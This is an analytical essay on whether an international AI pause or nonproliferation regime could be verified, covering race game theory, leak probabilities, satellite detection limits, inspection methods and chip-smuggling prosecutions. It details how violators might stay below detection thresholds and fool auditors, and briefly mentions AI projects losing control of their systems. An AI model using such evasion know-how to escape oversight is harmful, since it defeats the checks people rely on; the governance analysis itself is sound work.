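Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for a pause to serve each country's interests. They assume that a country that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. When the two rivals are equally capable, there is little uncertainty about who would win, and the winner takes the whole prize, their formulas give two thresholds. If a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause. If it is at least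 8.9 times as bad, each country should pause even while the other races. Between these values, the countries are in a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races.

If the loser kept 30 percent of the benefits, the thresholds would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A government that feared extinction would presumably estimate the cost to be far above all four thresholds. However, the model covers two countries that each choose once, in the open, and it leaves out secret cheating. Roussel and colleagues also expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more players.

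Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the much darker conclusion that a worse shared catastrophe does not deter countries in a race from deploying AI. Suppose deploying human-level AI costs 1, the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and everyone would lose 10 in a catastrophe. A country with no rivals would wait until safe AI was worth 12, where it breaks even (0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 0). In a race, each country deploys as soon as safe AI is worth 2. It expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't, so it faces the same risk of catastrophe either way and weighs only the 50 percent chance of gaining safe AI against the cost of deploying. If the loss from a catastrophe were 100, a country with no rivals would wait until safe AI was worth 102, but countries in a race would still deploy at 2.

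Tan and Carlsmith disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about waiting. In Tan's model, a country that waits lets its rival go first, whereas in Carlsmith's example both can wait. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the choice before a race begins. According to Tan, they find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

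This difference makes verification valuable, because a government that can see its rival has stopped has less reason to act as though a launch were imminent. But Tan expects transparency to become dangerous near the end of the race, when a country that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first. Sharing the benefits would reduce that temptation. If the loser received a quarter of them, the racers in the example would wait until safe AI was worth 4. With an equal split, neither would gain by going first.

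### A race that someone can win for good

The essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no rational government could choose to pause, however dangerous it thought superintelligence was. In many long rivalries, each side cooperates because it would lose the benefits of future cooperation if it cheated. Game theorists have proved versions of this, called folk theorems, for repeated games. But the first country to build superintelligence might gain permanent control, and its rivals could then never punish it. The essay contrasts this with nuclear war, in which the victim of an attack would notice within minutes and could retaliate.

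The essay claims the theorem requires some chance of the game continuing forever, but a high enough chance of another round is sufficient. Suppose two countries played repeatedly for Gan's payoffs and responded to any cheating by racing in every round afterward. A country that cheated would gain 0.7 once and lose 1.5 in each later round. Cooperation would therefore hold if each round had at least a 32 percent chance of leading to another, even though such a game would almost certainly end eventually.

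A more serious difficulty is that a cheater could deliberately end the game just when it had most to gain. Gan's agreement already accounts for this, since its countries choose only once at each review and a breakout that nobody discovers in time is final. They can still cooperate because the punishment comes before the cheater has won. In a stag hunt, they might not need punishment at all. The essay is therefore convincing only if a government could cross the decisive threshold with little risk of being discovered first.

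According to the essay, cheating may be hard to identify because forbidden work may look just like ordinary software development or safety research. One reader replied that governments could avoid much of this uncertainty by not building giant data centres or the most advanced chip factories. The author answered that capability matters, not compute, and that inspectors would struggle to tell whether a rival was using its chips for safety research or for a breakout. This is a problem for any pause that allows safety research on powerful AIs, and it gets worse as better methods reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

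The author also recommends choosing the action with the smallest possible regret. In the essay, a country that pauses risks permanent subordination, while one that cheats risks sanctions or an attack if its rivals catch it. But a cheating country might also lose control of the AI it builds, as the same reader pointed out. If that would be at least as bad as subordination, the argument no longer supports cheating.

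Governments might also threaten to sabotage a cheater's AI project, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers this a promising alternative to a race, but warns that it may not last. Better surveillance could make covert sabotage impractical, and AI projects might become very resistant to cyberattacks. Governments could then threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't intend their proposed standoff to last for decades.

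### Why these threats don't stop proliferation

The punishment in Gan's model is that the other country resumes the race. This could deter a government that wants a share of the post-AI world, but it would not deter a terrorist group, which has no share to lose and might even get better models to steal from a new race. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore keeps deterrence between states separate from its measures against terrorists.

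Some of those who could spread a dangerous capability can be deterred. A company that holds the weights of a dangerous model has money and a reputation to lose, and it usually wants to keep its most valuable product away from competitors. Tan suggests making AI developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification. Governments could apply the same idea to security by taking a company's deposit if its weights leaked. The company would then have a reason to spend more on protection, but this wouldn't prevent every mistake or stop a determined thief.

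The larger problem is that some violations are irreversible. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run before it finishes, the authorities can switch off the chips. Even if the run finishes, other countries may catch up before the violator gains a decisive advantage. Authorities can also reverse some violations of nonproliferation, for example by seizing smuggled chips or closing the account of a customer who is distilling a model. If a state steals a model's weights, it may at least keep them to itself. But once someone publishes the weights, other people can copy them faster than any government can respond.

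If the authorities had one day to respond after someone decided to publish the weights, then by Gan's formula, deterring even a violator with a government's payoffs would take more than 11 discoveries a month. That is about 200 times as much monitoring as either country in Gan's example would pay for. As the response time approaches zero, the monitoring required grows without limit. Governments therefore have to prevent a public release, because they can't rely on discovering it in time.

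Violating a pause can also do irreversible harm, if a secret project builds an AI that nobody can control or publishes the forbidden model. But the project usually has to train the model for months first, which gives inspectors time to find the project.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a related contest between states that secretly develop nuclear weapons and the inspectors who look for them. The states' ability to hide a programme initially scores 20 and the inspectors' ability to detect one scores 50, so the inspectors begin with a 30-point advantage. Commercial progress in AI and manufacturing steadily makes hiding easier, while detection tends to improve in jumps after a crisis. If hiding improves faster, the inspectors may lose their advantage.

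The uneven pace could also affect AI nonproliferation, though the scores are abstract and the model isn't meant to predict the future. AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons in one respect, because each new nuclear state has to obtain its own uranium or plutonium, whereas a single leaked copy of a model can supply everyone. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) similarly argues that the spread of AI would involve vastly more actors than a centralized weapons programme, and would be harder for regulators to see and stop.

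Governments may still find it easier to agree on nonproliferation than on a pause, because nonproliferation doesn't require them to stop their own research. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends models of the race to include growing risks from misuse and proliferation, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation. But an agreement between governments protects model weights only if every organization that holds them keeps them secure.

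### How small risks of a leak add up

Suppose N organizations hold the weights of a dangerous model, and each has a probability p of leaking them in any given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in Y years is:

1 − (1 − p)^(N × Y)

The following illustration assumes that p is 1 percent. This is an invented figure, not an estimate of any company's security.

| Organizations holding the weights | Chance of a leak within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
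|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 22% | 39% |
| 20 | 33% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Delaying the spread of a model by two years might therefore be realistic if five companies hold it, but a ten-year delay would be difficult if twenty do. The number of holders would also probably grow. If it started at five and doubled every year, the chance of a leak within five years would be 79 percent, compared with 22 percent if it stayed at five. Outsiders could also train an equivalent model themselves as the compute required fell.

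The assumption of independence probably makes these figures too high for a given p. Several companies might use the same vulnerable software, for example, so their leaks would tend to happen together and more years would pass without any. Companies could also learn from near misses and improve their security. But p might rise as a model became more useful and more people tried to steal it.

The same arithmetic applies to a pause, except that inspectors can interrupt a violation. Suppose five countries each have a 1 percent chance per year of attempting a secret breakout that would succeed if nobody stopped it. The chance of at least one success within ten years is 39 percent without inspections and 5 percent if inspectors catch 90 percent of attempts in time. By contrast, discovering 90 percent of leaks after publication would hardly reduce the risk.

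Nonproliferation would have to achieve the same reduction through prevention. To keep the chance of a leak within ten years below 10 percent, each of five holders would need a yearly risk of at most about 1 in 475. With 100 holders, the limit for each would be about 1 in 9,500.

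## Studies of what inspectors and satellites can detect

The two countries Gan describes can keep up a pause only while inspectors discover violations often enough to deter cheating. How often real inspectors would discover them depends mostly on how many chips a violator needs. Analysts can usually find a data centre with 10,000 H100s if its owner isn't hiding it. They have little chance of finding one with 100, and someone who has stolen a dangerous model may need only 20 chips.

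### Why hidden chips are the weak point

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that inspectors must control any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement. Inspectors therefore have to prevent owners from using monitored chips for forbidden work, make sure that new chips go only to monitored sites, and find the chips that are already elsewhere. For each job, Koopmanschap and Barten look for a breaking point, the facility size below which the known methods stop working.

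Monitoring known chips gets more expensive as the limit on training falls, because more people own enough chips to exceed it, but the monitoring doesn't become much less reliable. If inspectors can't tell what a set of chips is doing, they can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off.

New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies make them. TSMC produces almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. In the worst case, governments could halt production. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today. Even if that became possible, the factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

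The search for existing chips has no such last resort, because nobody can switch off a site they don't know about. Even so, the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding hidden ones.

Epoch AI had identified the sites that house about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 15 percent. It was looking only for large, conspicuous facilities, so a government that tried harder could presumably find many more. Epoch AI had also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, though knowing the owner doesn't always reveal the building. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could fill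 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each, or support ten simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's. A million is a rough upper limit, and there is no sign that any single violator has that many.

If governments tracked every new chip from the day the agreement began, inspectors might have to find the hidden stock of chips only once, because nobody could add to it and its chips would gradually become outdated. If tracking failed, inspectors would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasted.

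### Where satellite images stop helping

Data centres can be recognised from above by the equipment around them, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists as cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and must shed that power as heat, usually through rows of cooling towers or large chillers. Its building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them is unusual.

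A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning, so analysts have nothing distinctive to look for.

Joshua Clymer found the same pattern when he tested a program he had written to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly on this evidence. Four misses are too few to establish an exact limit, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Analysts would also have to investigate false alarms. If they scanned a million buildings and the program wrongly flagged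 one in a thousand, they would have 1,000 innocent sites to check.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images work well for following known sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, but poorly for finding unknown ones. Finding unknown sites is probably harder because it requires searching a whole country, not just recognising a data centre in a given image.

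Its two case studies show how useful images can be once analysts know where to look. In April 2025, the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that builders hadn't finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's site in Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines, although the permits covered 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from that October showed 12.

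Satellite images don't show the chips inside a data center or what they are doing. Estimates of the Memphis data center's power use, based on its cooling equipment, ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even with a perfect analysis of a building, investigators may not know who uses it. Epoch AI also warned that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing power. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites across North America, Europe and Asia.

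Electricity records could narrow the search, but only if utilities cooperate. According to a 2023 estimate, there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. In electricity records, a site with 100 H100s would look much like the millions of ordinary businesses that use power around the clock.

All these results are for owners who aren't trying to hide their sites, but a government that had decided to break a treaty would try. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. So 10,000 is a reasonable estimate of what a careless violator could run undetected, but it is too low for a competent state.

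The computing power that fits into 10 megawatts is also growing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. That would raise the computing power per 10 megawatts from about 8,400 H100-equivalents to 23,000. If analysts recognise sites by their heat and power, violators will be able to hide more computing power as chips improve.

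### What this means for each limit on training

A site at the breaking point, with 10,000 H100s, would perform 4×10¹⁸ operations a second if each chip achieved 40 percent of a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The table shows how long the site would need to reach various limits, and how many chips could reach each limit in a year.

| Limit on a training run | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach it | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Power those chips would draw |
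|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 80 | 0.08 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 month | 800 | 0.8 megawatts |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's run | 4 years | 40,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 80,000 | 80 megawatts |

Satellites would give almost no help in enforcing MIRI's draft treaty, which sets its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. A violator could break the rule in a long weekend at a site just small enough that analysts might miss it, or in a year with 80 chips, too few to see from above. The treaty therefore depends on its register of clusters, its tracking of new chips and people who report violations. Even at 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit in another proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, a site that analysts might just miss would need only a month.

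Two proposals would ban training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellites could help to enforce this limit, because a violator would need about 80,000 H100s to finish such a run in a year, and a site of that size is hard to hide. But the limit would hardly restrain today's developers, and lower limits that forbid more would be harder for inspectors to enforce.

Under a freeze at the size of Grok 4's training run, satellites would at first be a good safeguard, because 10,000 H100s would need four years to match that run. They would become a poor safeguard as training methods improved. Once the compute needed had fallen tenfold, the same chips could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 in 145 days. That fall would take about a year if the compute needed fell tenfold annually, and nearly six years if a strict research ban held the annual fall to 1.5-fold.

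Baker and colleagues similarly think that verification probably can't prevent the use of a specific amount of compute, or the spread of a specific capability, indefinitely. Inspectors would instead monitor frontier AI development while others prepared defences against the capabilities they expected. This is close to Toner's adaptation buffer, and it limits what either a pause or nonproliferation can achieve.

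### How to check declared sites

Inspectors at a declared site have a much easier task. They can count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. According to MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification, they could start almost immediately. A chip could also confirm roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in several places. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is near the server. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a software version of this check would cost less than $1 million over several years.

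The owner would keep a log containing the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model's weights to show what the chips had been doing. Inspectors could pick a few stretches of the log at random, repeat the work on hardware they trusted, and see whether they got about the same result. They would also have to check that the log was complete, which they could do by measuring the chips' power use with sensors and comparing it with the power the logged work should have needed. If the log covered only 700 of every 1,000 hours of chip use, the owner would have to explain the other 300.

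Companies and governments will not want a rival's inspectors to see their models. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that the owner give inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that commits the owner to specific data without revealing them. The owner could later load the data into a neutral data centre that both sides had checked. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the commitment, run the agreed tests and release only the results.

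A chip could instead keep and sign its own records, or refuse to run a forbidden job. This method would give inspectors the clearest view but is the furthest from being ready.

| Method | How ready it is |
|---|---|
| Chip counts and site inspections | Usable now, according to Ansari and MIRI |
| Whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work | Usable with fairly little preparation, according to Baker and colleagues |
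| Location checks by software, chip registers | Need engineering but no new research, according to Ansari |
| Monitoring devices attached to existing hardware | Perhaps several months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues; likely to be circumventable until research advances, according to Baker and colleagues |
| New chips that meter or block their own work | 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more to spread widely, by an estimate Ansari cites |
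| Chips that need several governments' approval for each large run | Speculative, according to Ansari |

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms in this way and finds that an international treaty would most need the least ready ones. By the estimate in the table, new chips would take five and a half to eight years to become common, so a five-year pause that began today would end before inspectors could rely on them. The chips would be more useful for a nonproliferation regime meant to last for decades, if chipmaking were still concentrated enough for governments to require them.

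Harack and colleagues are more hopeful because their plan doesn't depend on new chips. They judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion while assuming that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can train large models across many small sites. Some leading chips already have security features that could help, although Ansari notes that the features didn't yet work across the hundreds or thousands of chips in a frontier training run.

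Baker and colleagues are more cautious about devices attached to existing chips. Precise monitoring might need one device for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Replacing chips found to be insecure would cost even more, about $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

Inspectors can confirm fairly easily that a machine is off, so a complete halt could start before any of this technology was ready. A pause that lets companies keep serving customers or doing safety research would have to wait for the technology. At least for declared sites, this supports Krueger's argument that a complete stop is easier to enforce than selective permission.

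Until the hardware is ready, detection depends heavily on people willing to expose secret projects. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini listed 1,254. If each member of a secret project had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing it within a year, a project with 287 people would have a 94 percent chance of exposure, and one with 40 people would have a 33 percent chance. The 1 percent is invented, and real projects would choose loyal people and watch them closely. Still, at the start of Gan's example, a 32 percent chance of discovery within the 12-month window was enough to deter cheating. Whistleblowers could therefore help deter cheating even if they failed to expose most secret projects. They would become less useful as AI took over the work, because a project might then need only a few people.

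### Whether anyone could verify a research ban

A research ban could keep satellites useful for several years longer in the example above, but it would be much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less than the computing power of eight H100s. The upper limit on total computation for that half was around 10²¹ FLOP, which eight H100s could perform in about four days. A site at the limit of what satellites can detect is more than a thousand times larger than a cluster of eight H100s.

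The paper, by Aaron Scher of MIRI, lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking such a ban. Eight deal with covert projects, twelve with organizations that have declared themselves, and five with the use of known chips. The other three are nonproliferation measures.

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the most promising ways to detect covert projects. An American financial regulator already pays people who report violations 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could combine such rewards with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Scher also lists short-notice inspections under international warrants, lie detection and sting operations. The precedent for short-notice inspections is discouraging, because members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand inspections of one another but never have. Scientists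 have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

Declared organizations could let an AI system read all their code and report only possible violations to human inspectors. Inspectors would need a system that is hard to fool and proof that it had seen all the code, and neither is easy to get. Auditors could also work inside these organizations full-time, as inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978.

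Perhaps the most useful mechanism in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* would catch violators when they tried to use a discovery. A secret team might find a better training method on eight chips, but they would need many thousands to train a frontier model with it, and most clusters of that size would be monitored. Inspectors could check whether training code on those clusters used a method that was unknown when the ban began. This would work well at first, but each hidden discovery reduces the compute needed, until the team could do the final training on hidden chips as well.

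Making the research illegal would discourage many people even if inspectors rarely caught anyone. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress fell in proportion, a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed would slow to at most 1.26-fold. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, since the researchers who continued might be the most determined, and each would have less competition for the easiest remaining ideas. AI systems could also replace those who left. A covert project now needs both experts and chips, but once AI can do the research, it would mainly need chips. Inspectors would lose the interviews and personal contacts that help them detect small projects.

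Scher is still unsure whether countries could verify a research ban and names secret data centres as the hardest problem. Because estimates of what a ban could achieve differ so much, governments planning a long pause would be unwise to assume that research will nearly stop.

### What outsiders could see of a stolen or distilled model

Violating nonproliferation can take even less hardware. The table compares these violations with violations of a pause, assuming each H100 draws about one kilowatt, including cooling.

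| Activity | H100s needed | Power | Chance that an outside monitor notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run the size of Grok 4's, in 145 days | 100,000 | 100 megawatts | High, even if the owner tries to hide it |
| Training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, in a month | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Good, unless the owner hides it |
| Training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, in a month | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Low, without informants or records |
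| Running one copy of Kimi K3 | 20 | 20 kilowatts | Very low |
| Copying the weights | None | Negligible | Almost none, unless someone publishes them |

A nuclear inspector can weigh a stock of uranium and notice that some is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief could copy the 1.5 terabytes of a model like Kimi K3 in 20 minutes. The company that holds the weights might notice so much data leaving its network and stop the transfer. A foreign government or an international agency would normally learn of the theft only from the company, an informant or its own spies. Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state.

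The company that serves the stronger model is again best placed to detect distillation. It knows which accounts send unusual numbers of requests, and it can check who its customers are. Outsiders lack this information, and the training that follows may be too small for them to find. Ansari cites research that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used for the original training, and calls tracking it impractical for regulators. One percent of Grok 4's run would be 5×10²⁴ FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could perform in 145 days, and distillation can take far less. Testers might later notice that a company's model had improved more than its declared work could explain, but they would need access to the model, and such a result would only be a reason to investigate.

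A copy running on 20 chips draws about one five-hundredth of the power at which satellite searches begin to work. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale use largely outside their scheme, which covers thousands of chips running for months. They doubt that whistleblowers or power sensors would reliably reveal a few copies, because few people need to be involved and the chips' power draw could fall within the sensors' margin of error.

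Measurement errors matter much more for nonproliferation than for a pause. Suppose sensors at a declared site with 100,000 H100s accounted for 99 percent of the work, leaving the equivalent of 1,000 chips unexplained. Those chips would need about 40 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's, so an inspector enforcing a pause could reasonably ignore them. But they could also run 50 copies of a model like Kimi K3, and even one copy would matter to an inspector checking that nobody was running a forbidden model.

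Inspectors might eventually be able to confirm where every copy of a model is and how people use it, if developers encrypted the model so that only approved chips could read it. Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips, or devices that monitor all the data passing between them, might make this possible. MIRI thinks monitoring every copy would be difficult but perhaps feasible, provided that the model's owners can protect the weights in a small number of data centres. Both ideas depend on nobody having already stolen a readable copy, and neither would help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

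For now, inspectors enforcing nonproliferation could mainly check precautions. They could count the organizations that hold the model weights, test their security, and review how they screen customers and block dangerous requests. These checks might be quite thorough at five companies and would make a leak less likely, but they could not establish that none had happened. A leak is easy to detect when someone publishes the model openly, but by then inspectors are too late to prevent it.

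### Koonin's objection

In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), Steven Koonin of the Hoover Institution argues that AI development as a whole is harder for outsiders to detect than nuclear or biological weapons. He considers nuclear weapons the easiest to detect because they need large plants and rare materials. He places biological weapons in the middle because sellers of synthetic DNA can flag dangerous sequences and large trials are hard to conceal.

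Koonin argues that data centres have many uses, anyone can buy or rent the chips, and the main methods are public. To an outsider, he says, a rented cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model looks just like one forecasting the weather. Anyone can copy the finished weights and run them without producing a signal others could detect. He concludes that domestic oversight can make companies more accountable but can't constrain AI development worldwide. He also expects compliance to be lopsided, because outsiders could observe it in open democracies but would have to take an authoritarian state's word for it.

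No one has published a direct reply to Koonin's paper, but earlier work answers much of it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggested in 2025 that verification could cover the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests, the uses of a finished model and the size of the hardware. Harack and colleagues dispute the common belief that digital activity is harder to verify than physical activity. They point out that the internet already relies on cryptographic checks worldwide, and argue that similar checks could cover AI chips without exposing what their owners are working on.

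The evidence on large sites also contradicts Koonin's claim that a national AI programme has no distinctive footprint. Analysts can recognise big data centres from their cooling equipment and count the turbines beside them. The 70-billion-parameter model he uses as an example is about one-fortieth the size of Kimi K3. A company that rents out chips also has more information than an outsider. Ansari reports that programs have distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using measurements such as power draw and network traffic. The chip owners were cooperating in those tests, so nobody knows how well the programs would work against someone trying to mislead them.

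Koonin's point about unequal compliance is harder to answer. Harack and colleagues agree that spying and satellites can't reveal the details of all the computations in a rival's data centres, so inspectors need the rival's consent. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not how the United States and China would check each other. A government can refuse inspections, but under a strict agreement the refusal would count as evidence.

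Koonin is largely right about copying and running models, and about training runs small enough for 80 chips. His objection is much weaker against a pause at the present frontier, because a violator would need tens of thousands of chips to break it. His argument counts most against nonproliferation of AI capabilities, the AI policy that most resembles the nuclear nonproliferation he uses as a comparison.

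## What existing controls on chips and models have achieved

Nobody has yet carried out a frontier pause, but parts of AI nonproliferation have been tried. The longest test so far is of chip controls, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips past the controls, but Chinese developers still seem to be short of computing power. Restrictions on models are newer, and the best-documented ones delayed access by weeks or months.

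### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's. On that estimate, China had only about 9 percent of the world's total, counting the smuggled chips but not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

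Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. One begins with chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains. Indictments and press investigations describe cases totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI had to guess what share of all smuggling these represent. It chose a median of 25 percent, guided by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10 to 80 percent. If every allegation is true, that range implies that smugglers moved between about 350,000 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

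The other estimate starts from the number of dealers in China, where selling the banned chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 a year. The two estimates had medians of 530,000 and 700,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. The three figures are fairly close, but partly because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

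Trade records provide more independent evidence of smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though the records don't prove that the missing servers contained banned chips.

The 660,000 H100-equivalents could support six simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's if one organization held them all, but they went to many buyers. Some dealers sold only dozens of chips a month. Sales that small matter for nonproliferation but hardly for a pause at today's frontier.

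Chinese companies may also get chips legally when American policy changes. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering individual licences to sell China the H200, which has about the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. That many chips would provide more computing power than smugglers probably supplied in two years.

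### How smugglers fooled inspectors

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while pretending to be their final user. They also allege that workers repacked many of the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, and that at least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025.

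Epoch AI estimates the whole $2.5 billion purchase at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, so those few weeks would account for roughly 29,000. That would fill almost three data centres small enough for satellite analysts to miss.

To deceive auditors, the smugglers allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers that didn't work, and used a hair dryer to peel off serial-number stickers and move them to the replicas. Super Micro's compliance staff saw some of the replicas in August 2025, and the smugglers later set them out again for Commerce Department inspectors. Inspectors who only count boxes and read labels are easy to fool. But the replicas couldn't have responded to a timed signal or run a test calculation, so electronic checks would have exposed them.

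One of the three defendants, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court. Taiwan has indicted nine more people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia (Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*). If the charges are true, the smugglers had help from inside the companies that were supposed to screen buyers.

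A second case, involving the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, is still unresolved. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. American officials began investigating in 2024. In June 2025 they inspected the company with Singaporean police, and Nvidia stopped selling to it, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). The American criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Singapore's police had found no offence by then, but investigations there were also continuing, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

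Epoch AI equates the missing chips with about 111,000 H100s, which could do as much computation as Grok 4's training run in a little over four months. About two years after the investigation began, the public still doesn't know where the chips are. American officials may know more than they have disclosed, but a pause would need an answer within months, and one that other governments could trust. This case makes Krueger's worry that a lost shipment could wreck a treaty look reasonable.

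The Trump administration has charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. Investigators have therefore found at least some large diversions, which is mildly encouraging for a pause because those matter most to it. But a few big cases will dominate any such total, so their share doesn't show whether investigators usually find large diversions.

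### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies have also been able to use advanced chips by renting them in other countries, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't count those rentals.

Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips abroad. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the end of the Biden administration. This left doubt about whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia needed licences for Nvidia's best chips (Quartz, 2026). A year later, the Commerce Department said they had needed licences since 2023. A CBS investigation found another route, in which some Chinese-owned companies in the United States leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips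 Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

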